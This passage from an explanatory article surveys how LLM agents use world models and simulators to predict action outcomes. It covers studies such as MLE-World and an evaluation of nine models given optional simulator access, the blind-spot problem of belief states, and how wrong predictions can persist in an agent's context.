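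A validity check also doesn't show whether an action is wise. For example, putting a dirty mug in the coffee machine is as valid as putting in a clean one. WALL-E learns why actions fail only after they have failed, which is acceptable in a game but not when the action is a bank transfer.

### Knowing when to run the real thing

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, built a simulator that estimates its own reliability. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to predict a machine-learning program's printed output, including error messages and the program's score, without the long wait of running it. On 1,700 new programs, the prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training. The new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the roughly 497,000 programs used in training.

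The model gives a probability to each possible outcome, such as a clean run or a particular type of error. If no outcome is likely enough, the agent runs the program for real. It also runs any program whose predicted score is the best so far, because it must not submit a solution based only on a prediction. Agents that used the simulator to choose among four candidates scored up to 22.1% higher on average than an agent without it, and spent less time on real runs.

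This fallback suits programs that do no lasting harm when they fail. An agent that doubts its prediction about a payment can't test it by making the payment, so it has to check the account or ask the user. The same applies to *Seer* (2026), which predicts what a research agent's tools would return and compares possible calls before making one. An agent can safely run a search to check a prediction, but not a tool that sends a message.

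### Agents with a correct simulator

In the web studies, a program decided when to simulate and which actions to compare. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) left these decisions to the agent. Nine models that can read images had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, find their way to a place in a house, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes onto target squares. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. The table shows the average success rate with and without optional access to the simulator, and the share of tasks in which the agent used it at least once.

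| Model | Without simulator | With optional simulator | Used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available. GPT-5 improved on some tasks, from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% at pushing boxes, but its average doesn't show these gains. When Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to simulate every action before taking it, average success fell in all four kinds of task, and by more than when simulation was optional.

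The models could also use a video generator, Wan2.1, to generate scenes while answering questions about pictures. GPT-5 never used it. The two Llama models used it for over a third of the questions, but no model's average accuracy changed by more than about a point. These results are harder to interpret because the generated images sometimes contained flaws and the models' requests were often vague.

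Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the cases in which simulation did harm. Agents kept replanning without making progress, misread the results, or lost track of the goal. They also tended to simulate only their first guess. In the picture questions, the generator could turn a wrong guess into a plausible scene that seemed to confirm it. Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, but this may be because harder tasks prompt more simulations.

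The step limit may explain some of the losses. In Qian and colleagues' published procedure, each simulation uses one of a limited number of steps, so an agent that simulates has fewer left for real actions. The effect would be largest when agents are required to simulate. The study also left out Claude and Gemini models because of their cost, and newer models may use a simulator better.

Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, and Chae and colleagues' results offer some support for this. On WebArena's map tasks, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 11.6% of the time without simulation, 13.4% when it used a prediction to revise a single action, and 22.3% when the program compared predictions for several actions. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) instead trains the agent to decide when to simulate and how many steps ahead.

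### The car in the blind spot

Even a perfect simulator has to start from some description of the present. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is about to move into the left lane but has not checked its blind spot. If the simulator assumes the blind spot is empty, the lane change goes smoothly in every simulated future, and the car may then pull into another car.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that another car is present, and the simulator draws ten possible futures. The probability that none of them includes the car is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The simulator would have to draw 59 futures for a 95% chance of including the car at least once, or 299 if the chance of a car were 1%.

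An agent can't tell whether it is worth checking for more information just from the share of simulated futures that end badly, even if it simulates more of them. Suppose that 20% of the simulated futures for a lane change end in a collision. There may be a 20% chance that a car is in the blind spot now. Or the blind spot may be definitely empty, and the 20% may be the chance that a driver two lanes away will move into the same gap. Checking the blind spot would reveal a car that is already there, but not what another driver is about to do.

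Kumar and colleagues conclude that an agent should be able to query the belief state directly. One reply is that the simulator only needs a better starting point. Given an accurate belief state, it could simulate the lane change once with the blind spot occupied and once with it empty, and weight the results at 5% and 95%. It would then always account for the other car, and the agent could see which collisions depend on something it could check now. The simulator could even evaluate checking the blind spot first, as long as it also predicted what the agent would see and do next.

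This takes a lot of computation. With five candidate actions, ten possible present states and ten futures for each, one decision requires 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 predictions, and looking two steps ahead requires many more. If each prediction is a call to a language model, checking the blind spot usually takes less computation. The reply also depends on the belief state being accurate. If the belief state gives a car zero probability, the car will not appear in any simulated future. Kumar and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter, because WALL-E doesn't carry the belief state forward.

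### When the simulator is wrong

A wrong prediction can become an unsupported belief. Suppose an agent simulates a click on "Electronics", and the simulator predicts that the next page will offer a hard disk for $50. If that prediction stays in the context, the agent may later quote the price to the user as if it had seen it. Chae and colleagues examined 50 wrong predictions by their trained model and found that 42% described things that should not have been there, such as products the shop didn't sell. Newer models also made causal errors in HalluWorld, mispredicting the effects of actions.

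Errors build up over predicted steps as they do over real ones, so simulating more steps is riskier. WebDreamer's advantage shrank when it simulated two or three steps instead of one. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o imagined taking useful actions that weren't available on the predicted page. Every plan then seemed to lead towards the goal, so the scores no longer separated good plans from bad ones.

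Simulators can also go out of date. One that learned from last year's version of a website will keep predicting last year's checkout page.

The program running the agent can limit the damage by labelling predictions as such and deleting them from the context once the agent has acted. Before deleting a prediction, the program can compare it with the real observation. A mismatch means the simulator is wrong about how the environment works or the agent was wrong about its current state. WALL-E learns rules from such mismatches, and in the Mars environment these rules eventually corrected 92.3% of a collection of the language model's wrong predictions.

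The accuracy a simulator needs depends on the decision. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) examines whether the evidence justifies the particular change of action a world model suggests, rather than whether the model is accurate overall. For example, a web simulator can identify the right button even if it gets most of the page wrong. High overall accuracy may not be enough for a driving simulator, which can predict all the visible traffic correctly but miss a car in the blind spot.
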